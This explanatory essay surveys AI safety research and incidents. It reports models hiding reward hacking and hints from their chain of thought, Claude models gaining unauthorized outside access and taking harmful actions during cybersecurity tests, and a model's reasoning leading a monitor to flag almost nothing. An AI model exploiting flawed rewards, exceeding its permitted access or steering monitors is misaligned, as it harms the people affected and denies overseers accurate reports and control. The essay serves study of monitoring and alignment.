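In October 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A classifier can also fail without an attacker if nobody has turned it on, and measurements of its performance don't account for this. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

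### Misuse or misalignment?

Anthropic lists its jailbreak testing among safeguards against "AI misuse," and an alignment researcher has good reason to agree with that label. When someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon, the person has the bad intent, and the model is doing what its user asked. Stopping such tricks wouldn't show how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, and a deceptively aligned system could cause harm without a jailbreak.

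The Penn researchers use the words differently. Robey and colleagues describe jailbreaks as bypassing a model's alignment, by which they mean the training that is supposed to bring its output in line with human intentions. In that sense, every successful jailbreak is an alignment failure. If a few odd characters can stop a model from refusing, its training probably taught it to refuse certain kinds of prompts rather than to avoid the harm itself, even if the developer wanted the latter.

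The two problems also arise together in misuse detection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of detecting misuse by asking Claude, after each response, whether the conversation was potentially harmful. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It depends on Claude describing the conversation accurately, including its own behavior, even when it may have just given in to a jailbreak.

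### Answers that come from a program

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A plausible chain can still be unfaithful, because the model may have settled on its answer in some other way before writing the chain. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether this happened.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having a language model translate the question into a program, which an ordinary solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs. Since the answer is whatever the solver computes, the program can't be an explanation that the model made up afterward. The paper's authors, including Wong, were mostly at Penn.

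For example, if three boxes hold 12 eggs each and 5 eggs in total are broken, there are 3 × 12 − 5 = 31 good eggs. If the model mistakenly takes this to mean 5 broken eggs per box, it writes 3 × (12 − 5), and the solver returns 21. The answer is wrong, but the program did produce it, so anyone who reads the program can find the mistake.

This method was more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, which included arithmetic, planning and questions about family relationships. But the guarantee covers only the solver's part. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation remains opaque, so nobody knows why the model put the parentheses where it did. The method also needs a question that someone could turn into a program, so it suits arithmetic word problems much better than questions such as whether a patient should have surgery.

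### Checking each step

Most chains of thought are written in prose, so no solver can run them. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARES, a method for checking such chains one step at a time. Wong was again an author, along with others from Penn.

In prose, the model might make the egg mistake in two steps, writing first that each box has 7 good eggs and then that three boxes of 7 make 21. The multiplication is correct, so a checker that reads the whole chain may approve the second step even though it rests on a false one. ARES scores each step by how likely it is to be sound. To score a new step, it repeatedly picks a random set of earlier statements, including each one with a probability equal to its own score, and has a language model judge whether the new step follows from that set. If the claim about 7 eggs scored 0.1,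 it appears in about a tenth of the sets. The claim about 21 eggs follows only from those sets, so it also scores about 0.1.

The guarantee in the title is statistical. By a standard bound, about 185 random sets are enough to estimate one step's score to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. But the score depends on a language model's judgment of whether steps follow, and that model can be wrong. On long synthetic chains, ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3 percent at detecting errors caused by earlier mistakes. (F1 combines how many errors a method finds with how many of the errors it flags are real.) Its average across four benchmarks was 72.1 percent.

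A chain of reasoning can be sound without being faithful. For example, a model could copy 31 from an answer key and then write a correct calculation, and ARES would rate every step as sound.

### Planting a hint

Alignment researchers worry about that case. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested for it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint was sometimes a user's opinion and sometimes information the model shouldn't have had. If a model answered B without the hint and switched to C when the hint pointed to C, the hint had probably changed the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

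Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. For the most concerning hints, such as the improperly obtained information, the figures were 20 and 29 percent. Reinforcement learning on harder problems made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but the faithfulness rate leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

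Chen and colleagues also trained models in six environments with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their chain of thought less than 2 percent of the time. A hospital that read its dosing system's chain of thought might find no sign that the system had learned to sedate patients so that they would report less pain.

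Low faithfulness isn't proof of deception, because the hint may influence the answer in a way that the model can't put into words. Models can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the test may make chains of thought look less informative than they are on hard problems. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found that when models needed to write out their steps to solve a task, they could hide their intentions from a monitor only with a lot of help.

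That is a fair defense of reading chains of thought, but it weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues' percentages are for models that are now old, but these newer results give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

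### Reading what the model doesn't write

If the text is incomplete, researchers can look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description carried more information about the activations.

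Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had internally represented the situation as a test but hadn't written that down. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed them. Investigators with the tool were also better than those without it at identifying what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

But the training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true ones, so a description can read well and still be wrong. This was the original problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main protection. His team has largely moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help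 with safety within about 18 months.

For the question about eggs, Lyu and colleagues would have the model write a program, so that a person could check where the answer came from. Chen and colleagues would leave the model unchanged, give it the answer, and check whether it mentioned having seen it. The Penn approach builds a system whose reasoning people can check, but it works only for questions that fit such a system. Anthropic's researchers have to work with models that already answer almost any question, so they test whether those models describe their reasoning accurately.

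## How each side judges the other's priorities

Engineers and alignment researchers rarely review each other's work in print, so their spending is often better evidence of what they think of each other. The clearest example is a grant program that a government science agency and a funder of alignment research paid for together.

### A shared grant program

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program whose researchers later met at Penn, in February 2023. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in about 18 grants of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy, which also funds alignment nonprofits, recommended a $5 million grant to the program and categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

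Much of the call would suit a control engineer, since applicants had to state a precise notion of safety and name the environmental assumptions behind it. But NSF's list of undesirable behaviors included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives," which is close to what Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call goal misgeneralization. NSF also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that external testing would miss. It conceded that verifying a learned component for every possible input may be impossible, a common objection to formal verification among alignment researchers.

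NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a jailbreak defense like SmoothLLM wouldn't have qualified. By the 2025 workshop, attacks and defenses had their own working group. NSF also excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate. That partly addresses a worry among alignment researchers that safety money will pay for more capable AI, but a project with a real safety aim could still make models more capable as a side effect.

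In its first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects. Penn had two, one on reinforcement learning with safety guarantees and one, shared with UC Berkeley, on connecting a system's design to the monitoring of its behavior in use. NSF's announcement lists universities rather than investigators, so it doesn't show whether ASSET members received the money. The call allowed for more work on alignment questions than the first round funded. Only two of the eleven projects were mainly about generative AI. One of these, at Harvard, aimed to provide assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning.

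### Does industry neglect safety?

In *Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's participants argued that AI companies give safety less priority because its value is hard to monetize, and that this makes safety a good subject for publicly funded research.

This is wrong if it means that companies do little safety research. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and its tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness both date from 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published substantial safety work in 2025 and 2026. Companies also pay for outside research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with philanthropies in late 2023 to create a research fund of more than $10 million, about half the size of NSF's program.

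Some of this work has taken time away from the companies' products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new features. In April 2026 the company also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. The freeze is better evidence against the participants' claim than the reassignment, because any company has commercial reasons to protect its models and its customers' data.

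But the participants were talking about priorities, and Anthropic has described a case that supports their view. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it gave up. The other version's training left these tasks out and penalized unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that removing the tasks was probably a mistake.

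The staff doubted the quality of the tasks, and the drop in test scores was within the usual variation between training runs, so this wasn't simply a choice of profit over safety. Still, anyone who tried both versions could feel the difference in usability. The difference in alignment became clear only after something had gone wrong, so customers are unlikely to pay for better alignment.

It's less obvious that public funding would help in a case like this. $1.5 million wouldn't let a university train two versions of a frontier model to see which behaves better.

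### Extinction by 2030, or within a decade

The sharpest public disagreement came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade" and said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

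In 2026, Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, published *No — AI will not wipe out humanity by 2030, Penn experts say*. The headline cites "Penn experts" rather than ASSET, so the article is best read as the view of some Penn faculty.

The headline doesn't contradict Hubinger, whose decade runs to 2036. The newspaper's summary shortened his phrase to "within the decade," which sounds like 2030. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percent would fall before the end of 2030, so someone who accepted that figure could be 96 percent confident that humanity will survive until then. The headline is closer to a reply to Coxon, who did mention the end of the decade but wrote "could," whereas the headline uses "will not."

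A few days later the newspaper printed a critical letter from Mark Hellwig, a recent Penn graduate and doctoral candidate. *Existential risk shouldn't be hand-waved away* (Hellwig, 2026) begins with the example of driving on a highway without a seatbelt. The example suits this dispute because people wear seatbelts even though nearly every trip ends safely.

Philip Tetlock, a professor at Penn's Wharton School, puts the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.48 percent, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *AI has a 0.48% chance of killing a tenth of humanity* (2026). Killing everyone would include killing a tenth, so on this estimate the chance of extinction by 2030 is at most 0.48 percent, about an eighth of the 4 percent above. But even on the lower estimate the risk is hardly negligible, since a tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, and a 0.48 percent chance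 of losing that many amounts to about 4 million expected deaths.

Academics elsewhere responded much as the Penn experts did. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern called fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated but still advised caution. Security experts told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Hubinger could agree about the oversight. The two sides disagree much more about whether systems that don't exist yet should set today's priorities, which past incidents can't settle.

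### What alignment researchers think of academic work

Open Philanthropy judged academic safety research promising enough to give it $5 million. The foundation also gave $12 million to FAR.AI, an alignment nonprofit that passes money on to academics and independent researchers, as its page *Grantmaking* explains. FAR.AI has been more selective than NSF, considering only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it didn't have enough staff to evaluate an open competition. One grant went to a Berkeley researcher for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems, with chess and Go as test cases.

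When NSF was still considering whether to fund safety research, a commenter on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the alignment field, was pessimistic about the quality of the grants NSF would make. The comment, *How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make*, argued that private funders already had more money than good applicants to give it to, and had well-connected experts to pick those applicants.

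Alignment researchers such as Shah and Hatfield-Dodds are more positive about the engineering methods themselves, including shields and verified software, but don't think they solve misalignment.

### Misaligned models in competition

Some Penn researchers now start from the alignment community's premise. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody can build a perfectly aligned model, and ask whether a user could get the benefits of one by choosing among several misaligned models. Four of the five authors were at Penn, and two of them, Surbhi Goel and Aaron Roth, took part in the ASSET workshop. The UK's AI Safety Institute paid for part of the work.

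Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5. Company B's model adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug, so it ranks B above A, 0.7 to 0.6. Company A's model adds 0.2 to drug A. The average of the two models is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, which is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 for each drug. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking, so the average matches the doctor's preferences even though neither model does.

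The paper's main condition generalizes this. If *u*(*a*, *y*) is the value to the user of action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) is its value to model *i*, there must be nonnegative weights *wᵢ*, adding up to at most 1, and a constant *c* such that

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In the example, the weights are ½ and ½, *c* is −0.1 and ε is 0.

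In the simplest version of the result, the companies release their models, and the doctor evaluates them and uses only the one that serves her best. At equilibrium, when no company can gain by changing its model alone, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Take ε = 0 and suppose she did worse than with the aligned model. Any company could then win her over by releasing that model. At equilibrium no company would gain from this, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The doctor's preferences are a weighted average of the companies', so she must also like the current outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption that she did worse.

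Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is plausible. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the human and up to 100 rephrasings of it to represent imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the rephrasings matched the "human" much better than any single rephrasing did. They found similar results with movie ratings and real answers to opinion polls.

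The result depends on the models being misaligned in different ways. If both companies' models overstated the benefits of drugs compared with surgery, averaging them would not correct the error. More models help when the errors are random and independent, but the number required under the paper's bound is large. With ten actions and ten states, 415 models would be enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Fewer might be enough, since this is a worst-case bound, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they often use similar methods.

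Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that the doctor uses every model optimally and draws the right conclusions from its output. It also assumes that the models affect the world only through the user's decisions. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives advice, but not an agent that acts by itself, which can do harm before the user has decided anything.

### One set of incidents, two diagnoses

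Agents caused that kind of harm in the incidents behind Anthropic's September 2026 assessment. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a partner's configuration mistake had left them connected.

An engineer would recognize the problem from the car in the fog. The tests were safe only if nothing the models did could reach the real world, and that environmental assumption was false. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on this isolation as a single layer of defense. Its remedies, which a control engineer might also have chosen, are to isolate the environment, check the isolation before every evaluation, make sure the task is solvable, and run a monitor that can stop the model. It also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt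 instead of "You do not have internet access," because an instruction still holds when the configuration is wrong.

An alignment researcher would care less about the configuration mistake than about how the models handled evidence of it. Anthropic found that the models were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task and that they tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real. Better isolation wouldn't correct this bias. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from its incident, without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

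On this reading, the remedy is to change how the model is trained. Anthropic has been removing training tasks that reward cheating and adding impossible tasks that reward the model for stopping. In an experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these alignment tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic moved from the first reading toward the second. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. METR, an independent evaluator, has also agreed to investigate.

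A separate incident suggests that the engineer's reading is incomplete. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a mistaken assumption about isolation was not the cause. A clear statement of what was off limits and a live monitor might still have helped.

The alignment remedies aren't sufficient either. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the test is designed to provoke bad behavior and the models correctly thought it was a simulation. Even so, the lower rates are still too high to justify removing the isolation.

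The two problems also interact. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, the figure rose to about 50 percent. Removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, though. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.
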